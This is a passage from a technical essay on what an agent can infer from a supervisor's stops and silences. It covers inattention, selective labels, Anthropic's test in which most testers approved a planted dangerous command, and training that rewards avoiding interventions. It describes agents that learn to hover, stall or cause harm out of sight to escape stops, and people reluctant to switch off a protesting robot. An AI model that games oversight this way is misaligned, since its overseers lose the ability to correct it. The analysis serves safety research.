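In the right-hand column, the ratio can never exceed 1 / (1 − α), here 1.43, however long the silence lasts. It even falls slightly when the silence is very long, because in this model a watching person who doesn't mind the rug still presses the button by mistake about once in 56 crossings. A very long silence therefore suggests that nobody is there, in which case the robot can't learn anything from it about whether the person minds the rug.

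Most supervision falls between the two columns. If the person is present or absent for a whole day at a time, and the robot crosses the rug ten times a day for ten days without hearing from the person, the ratio is about 21. A robot that treated the same record as a hundred independent judgements would be almost certain that the rug is harmless. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of separate occasions when the person might have been watching, which a log of the robot's steps doesn't record.

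A stop can make the silences around it strong evidence again. Suppose the person says nothing while the robot crosses the rug, then stops it a minute later as it is about to hit a table. If the person is either present or absent for the whole session, they must have been watching when the robot crossed the rug, so that earlier silence again counts as evidence at 147 to 1.

### What the effort of stepping in leaves open

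Even a person who is watching may decide that a problem isn't worth the trouble. If c is the intervention cost, a perfectly reliable person stops the robot only when its continuation is worse than freezing by more than c. This puts the continuation on one side of a line:

After a stop: continuation < freezing − c

After silence: continuation ≥ freezing − c, or the person wasn't watching

Suppose each step on the rug loses an unknown number of points, x, so that continuing is worth 4 − 3x. Standing still is worth 0, and c is 2. A stop then shows that x is more than 2, and silence from a watching person shows that x is at most 2. If x is 1.9, the trip is worth −1.7 to the person, so they would rather the robot didn't make it, but they do nothing.

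If the robot knows c, the two bounds are equally precise. Usually it knows only that stepping in takes some effort. A stop still shows that the continuation was worse than freezing, and so that x is more than 1.33, because any effort the person made strengthens that conclusion. Silence no longer gives any bound, because the person might stay silent whatever the robot did if stepping in took enough effort. Assuming that c is zero is therefore safe when interpreting a stop, but it can lead to a false conclusion from silence. For example, if c is 2 and x is 1.9, the person stays silent and the robot wrongly concludes that x is at most 1.33.

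It is hard to tell from outside whether people do nothing because they aren't paying attention or because acting takes effort, and both seem to be common. Heiss and colleagues separated the two in the Medicare study by modelling first whether people consider changing plans and then whether they switch. They found that inattention was an important reason people kept their plans, but that the burden of switching also mattered, particularly for people less able or willing to choose carefully. A supervisor's silence may likewise come from inattention, the effort of stepping in, or both.

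How much silence reveals about quality also depends on what the person would step in for. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) measure this as the largest difference in true reward between any two ways of behaving that keep interventions to a minimum. If the person steps in whenever the robot departs from the single best course, the difference is zero, and a robot that is never stopped must be doing the best thing. The difference can be very large if the person steps in only to prevent one particular blunder. In the rug example with c at 2, a watching person would allow any trip worth −2 or more, and the best trip is worth +4, so trips that aren't stopped can differ by 6 points.

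### The outcome nobody sees

Stops and silence also differ in what people can check afterwards. If the person stays silent, the robot crosses the rug and anyone can then check the rug for mud, whereas a stop prevents the crossing and leaves no result to inspect.

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The recorded outcomes are therefore not a random sample, because the judge's decisions determine which ones exist. For our robot, silence corresponds to release and a stop to detention.

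The gap affects only some mistakes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working with a company that wanted to automate decisions about small loans. When a loan officer had approved an application that the program would have refused, the repayment records showed which was right, but when the officer had refused one that the program would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. Likewise, when a person lets a robot continue, what happens next is evidence of whether they should have stopped it, but when they stop it, there is no record of what would have happened if they had let it go on.

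A later inspection can therefore make silence more informative. Suppose the person inspects the floor every evening, whether or not they watched the robot during the day. If they hate having it on the rug (A), they find traces and complain 80% of the time. If they don't mind (B), they complain 2% of the time. An evening without a complaint favours B by 0.98 / 0.20, or 4.9 to 1. Combined with silence during the crossing, at 30% attention, the evidence favours B by about 7 to 1. If the person complained that evening, the combined evidence would instead favour A by about 28 to 1. If the person had stopped the robot by mistake, they would find a clean rug that evening under both hypotheses.

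The missing outcomes also limit what a designer can learn about the supervision itself. Suppose a strict supervisor watches 100 attempted crossings and stops 15. Of the 85 that go ahead, 1 leaves a stain. Without the stops, there would have been between 1 and 16 stains, depending on how many of the 15 stopped crossings would have left one. The width of this range equals the number of stops. The bounds in D'Amour's article, which explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, similarly widen in proportion to the share of cases that the human refused and the program would have accepted.

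A second supervisor with different standards can narrow the range. Suppose a lenient supervisor, assigned at random to similar crossings, stops only 10 in 100, and 10 of the other 90 leave a stain. This record alone puts the number of harmful crossings between 10 and 20 in 100. The strict supervisor's record shows that at least 84 in 100 are harmless, so the combined range is 10 to 16. Lakkaraju and colleagues also use differences between decision-makers in a method they call contraction, which compares human and machine decisions without having to infer the missing outcomes.

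Stronger assumptions are needed to fill in the missing outcomes exactly. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires two. First, among cases that look the same in the records, those with missing outcomes must not differ from the rest. This condition fails if a supervisor stops the robot because its wheels are wet and the robot has no sensor for wet wheels, since the stopped crossings would have gone worse than the ones that went ahead. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being allowed to go ahead.

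The second condition fails when people always make the same decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if experts always decide a certain kind of case the same way, a model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to those cases and may get them wrong. If every supervisor stops the robot at the edge of every rug, there will be no data on what happens when it crosses one. Their agreement is good evidence that they expect harm, but it can't show whether they are right. This hardly matters if they are expressing a taste, because people are the authority on what they like, but it matters a great deal if they stop the robot because they wrongly believe that its wheels leave marks.

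### When silence is the stronger signal

Our derivation assumed that an inattentive person never presses the button, but an elbow or a child might press it by accident. *SamWalker++* (2020), a recommender system that builds on the exposure idea, relaxes the corresponding assumption by giving users a small probability ε, such as 0.001, of acting on items they haven't seen. If we apply an ε of 0.001 to stops, the ratio for a stop at 30% attention falls from 55 to 49. With ε at 0.01, it falls to 25.

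The probability that the person is watching also no longer cancels out of the likelihood ratio. If ε is 0.01 and the person watches only 3% of the time, a stop favours A by less than 4 to 1, because a sizeable share of stops would be accidents. A stop is therefore much weaker evidence when the button is in an almost empty building than when the same button is in front of an operator.

People also stop agents deliberately for reasons that have nothing to do with a bad continuation. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, 7% of interruptions came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements partway through. Let u be the chance that something unrelated to the route makes the person stop the robot during a crossing:

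P(stop) = u + (1 − u) · α · p

P(silence) = (1 − u) · (1 − α · p)

Stops for unrelated reasons weaken the evidence from a stop, much as inattention weakens the evidence from silence. This time the extra term cancels from the ratio for silence, which stays at 1.42 when α is 0.3. But if unrelated reasons end just 3% of crossings (u = 0.03), the ratio for a stop falls from 55 to 9, and it can never exceed 1 / u, or 33.

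Silence becomes the stronger signal when false alarms are more common than misses. For stops made for unrelated reasons to cause this, there have to be many of them. At 30% attention, they would have to end 41% of crossings. At 90% attention, 8% would be enough. Habit can also make silence the stronger signal, as it did when an overloaded student in a primary school vetoed most of a robot's suggestions, including good ones.

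Silence can also be the stronger evidence when stopping loses very little. Suppose the button only pauses the robot, and the person can then steer it around the rug, losing a tenth of a point. Pausing is worth 3.9 points under either hypothesis. Someone who hates the rug will almost always press the button if they are watching, since letting the robot continue is worth −5. Someone who doesn't mind is nearly indifferent between 3.9 and 4, and presses it almost half the time, perhaps just to check. A pause therefore favours A by only about 2 to 1. At 90% attention, silence favours B by nearly 6 to 1, and it remains the stronger signal as long as the person watches more than about 68% of the time.

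Finally, enough silences can outweigh a stop if the robot has good grounds for believing that the person was watching. Suppose someone stops the robot at the rug on Monday, then lets it cross on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. We assume that their preferences haven't changed and that whether they watch on one day is independent of whether they watch on the others. If they watch 90% of the time, the record favours a harmless rug by about 14 to 1, and Monday's stop looks like a slip. If they watch 30% of the time, the same record favours a hated rug by about 19 to 1.

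## Can approval be told apart from inattention?

We often can't tell approval from inattention using stops and silences alone. Suppose two people take turns supervising our robot as it crosses the rug. One is strict but seldom looks up, and the other is tolerant and always watches. They may stop the robot equally often.

| | Strict, rarely looks | Tolerant, always looks |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost per step on the rug | 3 | 1.05 |
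| Value of the whole continuation | −5 | +0.85 |
| Chance of watching | 30% | 100% |
| Chance of a stop if watching | 99% | 30% |
| **Chance of a stop per crossing** | **30%** | **30%** |

The tolerant person slightly prefers that the robot cross rather than halt, but with β = 1 they still often stop it. If the only way to the goal leads across the rug, the robot should stay put for the strict person and cross for the tolerant one, but it can't tell from its log which of them it is working for. The frequency of stops depends only on how often the person is watching multiplied by the chance that they stop the robot when they are. A longer log would give a more precise estimate of this product but wouldn't separate the two factors.

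The order of the stops can help tell the strict person from the tolerant one if attention comes in stretches. If the strict person watches on only three days out of ten, they stop nearly every crossing on those days and none on the others, while the tolerant person's stops are scattered over all ten. But someone whose mood changes from day to day would produce the same clusters. To be surer, the robot needs to know when the person was watching, how they respond to something they would certainly object to, or how their stops change when more is at stake.

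### Sensing whether anyone is watching

A camera that tracks the person's gaze could show the robot whether they were watching when they stayed silent. In the rug example, silence favours a harmless rug by 147 to 1 if the person was watching, and is no evidence if they weren't. If the robot can't tell these cases apart and the person pays attention 30% of the time, the ratio is the 1.42 to 1 we found earlier.

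The sensor has to be very accurate to recover much of that. Suppose its reading is correct 90% of the time. Because the person watches only 30% of crossings, a reading of "watching" is right 79% of the time, and silence during that reading favours a harmless rug by only 4.7 to 1. People can also look at something without thinking about it. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, caution that eye-tracking data correlate with what shoppers consider but don't measure it directly.

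*Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) presents a learning method in which a robot acts differently depending on whether a person is watching. The robot earns rewards from its task, and the person can also mark its actions as good or bad. While the person is watching, the robot tries actions they haven't yet seen about half the time, and otherwise prefers actions with more good marks than bad. When nobody is watching, it sticks to the latter if it has any. If the person watches an action without comment, the robot records it as seen but not as good, so the method never treats silence as approval.

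In simulation, a robot had to push a cup to a spot at the edge of a table without knocking it off. When the teacher paid attention during 20 of 100 attempts, a method that accounted for attention produced a 44% larger area under the robot's reward curve than an otherwise similar method that ignored it. The advantage shrank to 26% when the teacher watched half the time and to 6% when they always watched.

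The researchers then tried a real robot with ten people, who sat behind a curtain during the unattended attempts. Over the 20 attempts of each session, the two methods didn't differ significantly. The experimenters had scheduled when people would pay attention, so the robot didn't have to sense it. The study therefore supports the idea that knowing about attention is useful, at least in simulation, but doesn't show how well a robot could detect it. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) tested a later version with people who had other work to do. These people completed 77.5% more of that work than with the original method while giving the robot 48.5% less feedback, and the robot performed no worse.

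### Planted errors and direct questions

To estimate how often a person is watching, the robot can deliberately make errors that any watching person would stop, and record the share that the person stops. Suppose someone who is watching catches such an error 99% of the time. A strict person who rarely looks is then 70 times as likely to miss it as a tolerant person who always looks, so a single miss can be almost enough to show that the person's silence reflects inattention rather than approval.

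Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate can't show this on its own, because attentive users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were fine.

The company therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

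These testers had to click to approve, but Anthropic could learn little more from that click than from silence. Even if people approved every harmless command, an approval would favour "harmless" over "dangerous" by only 1.16 to 1, and by 1.05 to 1 late in a session. A rejection is better evidence. If people reject 3% of harmless commands, as the overall approval rate suggests, a rejection favours "dangerous" by about 4.5 to 1.

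The test probably makes people look less attentive than they are in their own work. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and some may have read the command without recognising the danger. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, people would have to be several times more attentive in ordinary use before a single approval meant much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan that had a similar result. 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

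Planting errors is harder for a robot, which can't swap the text of a request. It could announce that it is about to push a vase off a table and then not do it, but people who learn that some alarms are false may stop responding to real ones. Others may watch more closely once they know about the tests, and then the results no longer show how attentive they were during earlier silences.

The robot could avoid the pretence by asking directly. If the person said nothing as it crossed, it could ask whether they saw it cross and whether they minded. The first answer concerns attention and the second concerns preference, which are the two parts of the product. But each question takes time, and people may not remember what they saw.

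The form of the question seems to matter too. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. Without planted errors in the plans, we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

### Raising the stakes

The robot can also learn from natural variation in how much harm it does. Suppose its wheels are sometimes clean and sometimes muddy, and the mud changes how many points it loses for each step on the rug.

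| Loss per rug step | Strict person stops | Tolerant person stops |
|---|---|---|
| Half the usual | 19% | 8% |
| Usual | 30% | 30% |
| Double | 30% | 91% |
| Triple | 30% | Almost 100% |

The strict person already stops nearly every crossing they see, so their stop rate levels off at 30%, which is the probability that they are watching. This inference assumes that a watching person would always stop a sufficiently bad crossing, and that muddy wheels don't make anyone look up. If the mud makes the wheels squeal, the strict person's stop rate will rise as well.

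Abaluck and Adams-Prassl turn this last complication into a source of information. They study people who can keep a default product or switch to another. In the simplest version of their model, a person is either asleep, and keeps the default, or awake, and compares everything on offer. With μ as the probability of being awake:

P(keep the default) = (1 − μ) + μ · P(choose the default if awake)

P(switch to product j) = μ · P(choose j if awake)

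For someone who is always awake, only differences in price matter. Raising the price of the default by $100 has the same effect on switching as cutting the price of every rival by $100. But a sleeping customer can't respond to a rival's discount, whereas a big enough increase in the price of their own product might wake them. If people respond more to the default's price than to the rivals' prices, the gap reveals how much the default's price affects attention:

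d ln μ / dp₀ = (1 / s_j) · (ds_j / dp₀ − ds₀ / dp_j)

Here p₀ and p_j are the prices of the default and of product j, and s₀ and s_j are the shares of people who choose them.

For our robot, the default is to continue crossing and the rival is to halt. Suppose a person finds the two equally good and watches 30% of the time, so they stop 15% of crossings. If halting becomes 1 point better, the stop rate rises to 22%. If instead the crossing becomes 1 point worse and the noise raises attention to 40%, the stop rate rises to 29%. Halting is better by 1 point in both cases, so the stop rate is a third higher in the second case because attention is a third higher.

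This method shows changes in attention but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would pay attention if the default became bad enough, then use those changes to work back from full attention.

### What the method found in Medicare

They applied a fuller version of the model to 79,286 people with Medicare prescription-drug plans in 2008 and 2009, of whom 93.7% kept their plan from the year before. Switching was almost three times as sensitive to the premium of a person's own plan as to the premiums of other plans. In the model, this gap is due to inattention, and they estimate that only about 15% of people considered any other plan in a given year. Since 6.3% switched, roughly two in five of those who considered another plan must have switched.

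The standard model assumes that everyone compares all the plans, so it can explain why so few people switch only if switching is as bad for them as losing $1,224. Allowing for inattention reduces the figure to $287. Ignoring inattention is the same mistake as programming a robot to treat every silence as approval, and here it made people's attachment to the default look about four times as strong as it was.

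Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also tested their method in a laboratory, where they knew which products people had seen. They paid 149 Yale students in money and goods to make 50 choices each from random selections of ten products. The method used only these choices to estimate how likely each product was to be on the screen, and its estimates were reasonably accurate. The standard model put the effect of price at less than a third of its true size. But the experiment tested the version of their model in which people notice or miss each product separately, not the version with sleeping and waking, which is closer to supervision.

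Two of the method's assumptions are doubtful for a supervised agent. The first is that hidden influences on attention are unrelated to hidden influences on preference. Someone who has just bought an expensive rug may both object more to the agent crossing it and watch the agent more closely.

The assumption that extreme behaviour gets everyone's attention is the more serious problem, because it fails when the person has left the building. If the person is away 70% of the time, whatever the robot does, the frequency of their stops responds equally to crossing getting worse and halting getting better. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that this kind of inattention leaves no asymmetry. Their formula would then put attention at 100% throughout, and the robot would mistake absence for approval. The method suits a person who is dozing beside the robot, but to detect absence the robot needs a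 sensor or a planted error.

### People who choose against the default

*Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) infers preferences without modelling attention. It compares what people choose under one default with what similar people choose under the opposite default. Anyone who rejects a default must have made an active choice, so that choice reveals a preference. People who keep a default may like it or may never have thought about it.

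Their method needs four assumptions:

- What people prefer doesn't depend on which option is the default.
- The people who face one default are comparable to those who face the other.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
- Nobody wants an option only when it isn't the default.

In a 2018 working paper, Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American firm that changed its pension scheme. When employees had to sign up, 49.1% did. After the firm began to enrol new employees automatically, 85.9% stayed in and 14.1% opted out. Adding the 49.1% who signed up to the 14.1% who opted out gives the 63.2% of employees whose choice doesn't depend on the default, and 77.7% of that group prefer the pension.

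The remaining 36.8% go along with whatever the firm sets up, so their choices alone don't show what they want. Across all employees, the share who prefer the pension could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%. Goldin and Reck narrow this to 75% by assuming the passive employees want the same as active ones of the same sex and race and similar age and pay.

A designer could run the same experiment with robots, randomly assigning half to cross the rug unless someone stops them and half to wait at the edge unless someone waves them on. Suppose people stop 30% of the first group and wave on 20% of the second. Then half of all cases reveal a preference, and 60% of those preferences are against crossing. In the other half, people would stay silent under either default, so the overall share against crossing could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

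Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the other assumptions are harder to meet when people supervise a robot. The default can change what people want, because a robot that waits at the edge may seem to be warning of a problem, and waiting also delays the trip. Someone who wrongly expects the robot to leave marks will prevent the crossing under both defaults, although they might welcome it if they knew it would leave none. The student who vetoed a teaching robot's valid suggestions to keep control of the pace might have chosen some of the same actions herself if the robot had waited for her. The formula cannot distinguish people like her, who go against whichever default they are given, from people with firm preferences.

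### Automatic approval in coding agents

Coding agents offer a natural example of a changing default. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked before it acted, and people who didn't want to be asked had to change a setting. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped these requests entirely. By Goldin and Reck's reasoning, these users revealed that they preferred fewer interruptions, but not that they liked every command that ran as a result.

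On 14 August, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Keeping this setting reveals less about a user's preferences than choosing it did before the change, since the user may never have considered the alternative. Users now reveal a preference by turning approval requests back on.

Experienced users still pay some attention. Anthropic's figures from earlier in 2026 showed that they approve everything automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* presents this as more freedom without much more intervention, though the interruption rate nearly doubles. Users must be following a turn to interrupt it, so experienced users' interruption rate, about 9% of turns, is a lower limit on how often they are watching.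 The rise might reflect closer attention, or harder tasks on which the agent goes wrong more often.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. While 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed, 64% often approve at least one type of action, such as reading sensitive files or running privileged commands, without looking closely. That share was nearly as high among people who carefully review the agent's code (61%) as among everyone else (67%). A robot therefore can't assume that a person who checks its results carefully also checks how it got them.

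Many people seem to be strict about what agents may do but rarely check what they are doing. In the same survey, 62% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. People who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% versus 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each person used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, but they suggest that people who care about a risk don't necessarily watch for it.

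Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may come from fatigue. They also recommend letting users indicate whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

### Watching, and still silent

A person can watch a robot closely, dislike what they see, and do nothing. Some people are reluctant to switch a robot off. In *It was Tragic* by Oberlender and Erel (2025), 40 students sorted screws while a robotic arm seemed to follow their work with interest, and the students then turned the arm off. When its motors all cut out at once, as they normally do, most students said the arm had died. When it slowly folded itself up first, most said it had gone to sleep.

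All of these students had instructions to press the button, so the study doesn't show that such feelings prevent stops. Earlier experiments that Oberlender and Erel review come closer to showing this. Bartneck and colleagues found in 2007 that people hesitated more before turning off a robot that was intelligent and agreeable. In a 2018 study by Horstmann and colleagues, people tended to leave a robot on when it protested. A likeable robot should therefore infer less approval from silence than a dull one, and a gentler shutdown might make silence more informative.

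Suppose stopping our robot feels bad enough to outweigh 6 points. A watching person who hates the rug will then stop it only 27% of the time, so their silence favours a harmless rug by about 1.4 to 1. Silence from someone who is away 70% of the time is roughly as strong as evidence. A gaze sensor would not detect this problem, because the person is watching.

A planted error that is too serious would mislead the robot. If the robot pretends to be about to knock over a child, even the most reluctant person will press the button, and the robot may conclude that their silence about the rug is approval. Planted errors should be about as bad as the behaviour in question. The robot can then measure how often people let something that bad pass, whether because they are absent or because they are embarrassed to intervene, and use that rate to interpret their silence.

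People may also defer to the agent. Goldin and Reck think employees are unlikely to take automatic enrolment as advice from their employer, because those hired under the old rules didn't move to the new default contribution. A robot's owner has more reason to defer, since the robot may have sensors and maps that the owner lacks.

Others stay silent because they can't tell whether anything is wrong. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understand an agent mainly through what they can see and review, and are less sure how it makes decisions or uses data. If asked whether they minded what the agent did, these people could only say that they don't know.

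### When silence can count as consent

Philosophers have also asked when silence counts as agreement. In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who announces a new meeting time and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. Simmons argues that silence counts as agreement only if people know that objecting is appropriate, have a reasonable and clearly limited time to do it, can do it easily, and won't suffer badly for it. He used these conditions to argue that people don't consent to a government merely by continuing to live under it.

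| Condition | Robot crosses while the person is next door | Coding agent with automatic approval | Robot announces the crossing and waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that an objection is in order | No | In general, but seldom for a particular action | Yes, if they notice the announcement |
| Has enough time, with a clear end | No | Often not, since a command can finish in a moment | Yes, if the wait is long enough |
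| Has an easy way to object | Only if a button is within reach | Yes, while the agent is running | Yes |
| Won't suffer badly for objecting | Usually | Usually, though work may be lost | Usually, though the delivery may be late |

The conditions correspond closely to the quantities in the earlier formulas. Someone who doesn't know about the crossing, or has no time to react, counts as inattentive. A button that is hard to reach, or a penalty for pressing it, raises the intervention cost. When all four conditions hold, silence gives about the strongest evidence of approval that it can.

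A person can consent to something without preferring it. They may let a robot cross the rug because guests are waiting for their drinks, and still wish it had gone around. Their silence gives the robot permission for this crossing. It also shows that stopping the robot seemed worse to them at the time, but not that they like having it on the rug.

The arrangement also becomes less effective with use. Anthropic's testers had to answer each request before the agent could continue, and by the fiftieth request only about one in twenty noticed a dangerous command. An owner who hears every crossing announced may learn to ignore the announcements, so the robot should announce only the crossings where it is unsure how the owner would answer.

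## What does an agent learn if it is rewarded for not being stopped?

An agent can also skip the question of what a stop or a silence means, treat each interruption as bad in itself, and learn to provoke fewer of them. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, train robots in this way:

1. The robot acts while a person watches. The person can take over for a few steps and then hand back control.
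2. The robot's last step before each takeover gets a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0.
3. All the steps go into a growing store of data, which starts with a few demonstrations, also labelled 0.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot to earn as much total reward as it can, and the cycle repeats.

Nobody has to write a reward function for the task. The robot gets the best possible total, 0, if nobody ever interrupts it, so silence counts in its favour whether or not anyone was watching.

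### Why it can outperform a clumsy supervisor

Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard. RLIF instead penalises the step that led to the braking, and reinforcement learning carries the penalty back to earlier steps. With a penalty of −1 and a discount of 1% per step, a car ten steps away from a certain takeover has an expected return of −0.90. The car therefore learns to avoid such situations, even if the driver's reaction was poor.

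The method needs the timing of interventions to be informative. In the simulations, the supervisor judges actions by a standard that can be much better than their own skill. If the robot's action is worse than what the supervisor would have done by more than a tolerance δ, the supervisor steps in with a high probability, such as 95%. Otherwise, they step in with the remaining probability, which is 5% in this example.

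The table shows results with the weakest simulated supervisors. A score of 100 means expert-level performance, except in the pen task, where the score is the success rate.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, randomly timed interventions | HG-DAgger | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
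| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

RLIF far outperformed its supervisors, but they were much better at judging than at acting. When the researchers also made the weakest supervisor in the walking task a poor judge, the score fell from 103 to 34.

The penalty may not fully explain the robots' performance either. A robot could have avoided most interventions by copying its weak supervisor exactly, so avoiding them didn't require outperforming the supervisor. The robots also started with 10 or 50 recordings of expert performance, all labelled with the highest reward available. In the hopping task, RLIF scored 75 even when the timing of interventions was random and so carried no information.

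With a real person supervising a robot arm, RLIF took six rounds, or about 20 minutes, to learn to fit a peg into a tight hole, and then succeeded in all 20 test trials. It took seven rounds to learn to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate.

### What the guarantee covers

Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained robot falls short of the best possible behaviour:

shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_person) + δ · ε / (1 − γ)

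Here V* is the total reward of the best behaviour, V_judge is what someone would earn by acting on the supervisor's standard, and V_person is what the supervisor earns. ε is how often the robot's actions differ from the supervisor's, and γ is the discount factor. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, γ is 0.99, δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, the last term is 5 points out of a possible 100.

For imitation, the paper gives the same bound with only V* − V_person as the leading factor. It concludes that RLIF is at least as good, although a smaller upper bound doesn't by itself guarantee a smaller shortfall.

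The theorem's assumptions also exclude the very clumsy supervisors in the simulations. The proof assumes that the supervisor steps in whenever an action falls more than δ short of their standard, and that their own actions would never provoke an intervention. The supervisor is therefore never more than δ worse than their standard at any step, which limits the gap between V_judge and V_person to δ / (1 − γ), or 10 points in the example.

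### Later versions add a reason to do the task

*GAINS* (2026) compared RLIF's original reward with a version that also rewarded success and penalised unsafe behaviour, on a cabinet-opening task. Agents trained with the two rewards did about equally well for 3,000 steps. The agent with the original reward then deteriorated rapidly, because it was mainly learning to avoid interventions.

*Res-HIL* (2026) keeps a reward for completing the task and spreads the penalty over several steps before each takeover:

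reward = task reward − λ · ρ^i

The last step before the takeover has i = 0 and gets the full penalty λ, the step before it has i = 1, and so on. With ρ at 0.5, each step gets half the penalty of the step after it. The method also caps the total penalty in a run, so that frequent takeovers can't outweigh success.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) balances reinforcement learning against imitation. In one test, its robot reached a steady 100% success rate after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. The robot also worked faster than its human operators on two tasks, inserting a USB plug and closing a bin. These results support the idea that a robot can surpass the person correcting it, but they don't show that avoiding corrections is enough to achieve this.

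### The lander that stayed in the air

Pronovost and colleagues tested RLIF's objective with stops alone. In one version of Lunar Lander, a simulated supervisor stopped the craft only if it was descending too fast near the ground. The agents learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground, and so never landed.

The paper explains this with a theorem. Reinforcement learning algorithms often include a small bonus for varied actions. If an agent can avoid every stop, RLIF with a very small bonus trains it to act as randomly as it can without being stopped. The stops rule out some behaviour, but the objective doesn't favour landing over hovering.

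No other rule for choosing among the remaining behaviours is always right, because whichever behaviour it picks, another is better under some reward function. The choice matters little only if the stops leave behaviours of similar value.

The researchers' own method, RIFT, penalises the agent both for being stopped and for departing from its starting policy. If that policy has some skill at landing, the agent keeps it. In Lunar Lander, with a supervisor who judged every action, RIFT succeeded in 99% of trials and RLIF in 62%. When each stop came 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded in 99%, but RLIF in only 1%. But RIFT can't supply skills that the starting policy lacks. When that policy had learned only to avoid stops, it succeeded about half the time, and RIFT barely changed it.

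Agents can learn to avoid stops even when there is no penalty for being stopped. In another test, a stop carried no penalty but ended the run. The agents still learned to avoid stops and their success rate collapsed, because an agent loses the reward it expects from later steps when the run ends. Pronovost and colleagues therefore have the learning algorithm estimate what the agent would have earned if the run had continued.

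### Why the fewest stops can mean the wrong behaviour

Suppose the person supervising our robot hates having it on the rug, has only a stop button, and presses it according to the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The robot can behave in five ways:

| Behaviour | Value to the person | Chance of a stop | Average RLIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes around the rug to the goal, in full view | +4 | 1.8% | −0.018 |
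| Crosses the rug, in full view | −5 | 99.3% | −0.993 |
| Carries too many drinks around the rug and spills them at the goal | −6 | 1.8% | −0.018 |
| Scratches the floor of a back room that nobody can see | −5 | 0% | 0 |
| Stays where it is | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The person prefers the first behaviour, but scratching the back room and staying put both score higher, because the person occasionally stops even a route they like by mistake. The objective also gives the same score to the good route and the one that ends in a spill, because the person expects both to be worth +4, and a stop after the spill would come too late to prevent it.

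Inattention causes this kind of reversal only if it is uneven. If the person watched 30% of everything, all the penalties would shrink by the same proportion and stay in the same order. But if the person always watches the route around the rug and sees the back room less than about 1.8% of the time, scratching the floor there scores better than the good route.

If supervisors behaved as RLIF assumes, a robot could not avoid intervention by staying put. Someone who could take over would do so once the robot had wasted enough time, whereas pressing stop on a stationary robot achieves nothing. The assumption fails for the drinks and the scratched floor, because people can't react to harm they don't know about or foresee.

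### A penalty or a piece of evidence

An agent that is uncertain about the reward function can draw different conclusions from the same record. Nobody could have stopped it in the back room, so silence there was equally likely whether or not the person minds scratches. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the agent's beliefs about scratches don't change. If the agent knows that the person didn't foresee the spill, it can treat their silence as approval only of the safe delivery they expected.

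The two agents also have opposite reasons to let a person decide. The table compares them in the one-move off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, again with a rational person and a belief centred on zero.

| Robot's choice | Expected reward if each stop costs 1 point | Expected value if the robot cares about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
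| Wait for the person | −0.50 | +0.40 |

The penalised robot can only lose by waiting, while the uncertain robot gains less from waiting as it grows more confident. If its belief is centred on +1, waiting gains 0.08 points over acting at once. At +3 the gain is about 0.0004, which a small burden of asking would outweigh.

Uncertainty also doesn't help if the agent is wrong about what the person could see. If our robot assumes that someone was watching the back room, it will take the silence as strong evidence that scratches are harmless.

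### Learning from someone who sees only part of the run
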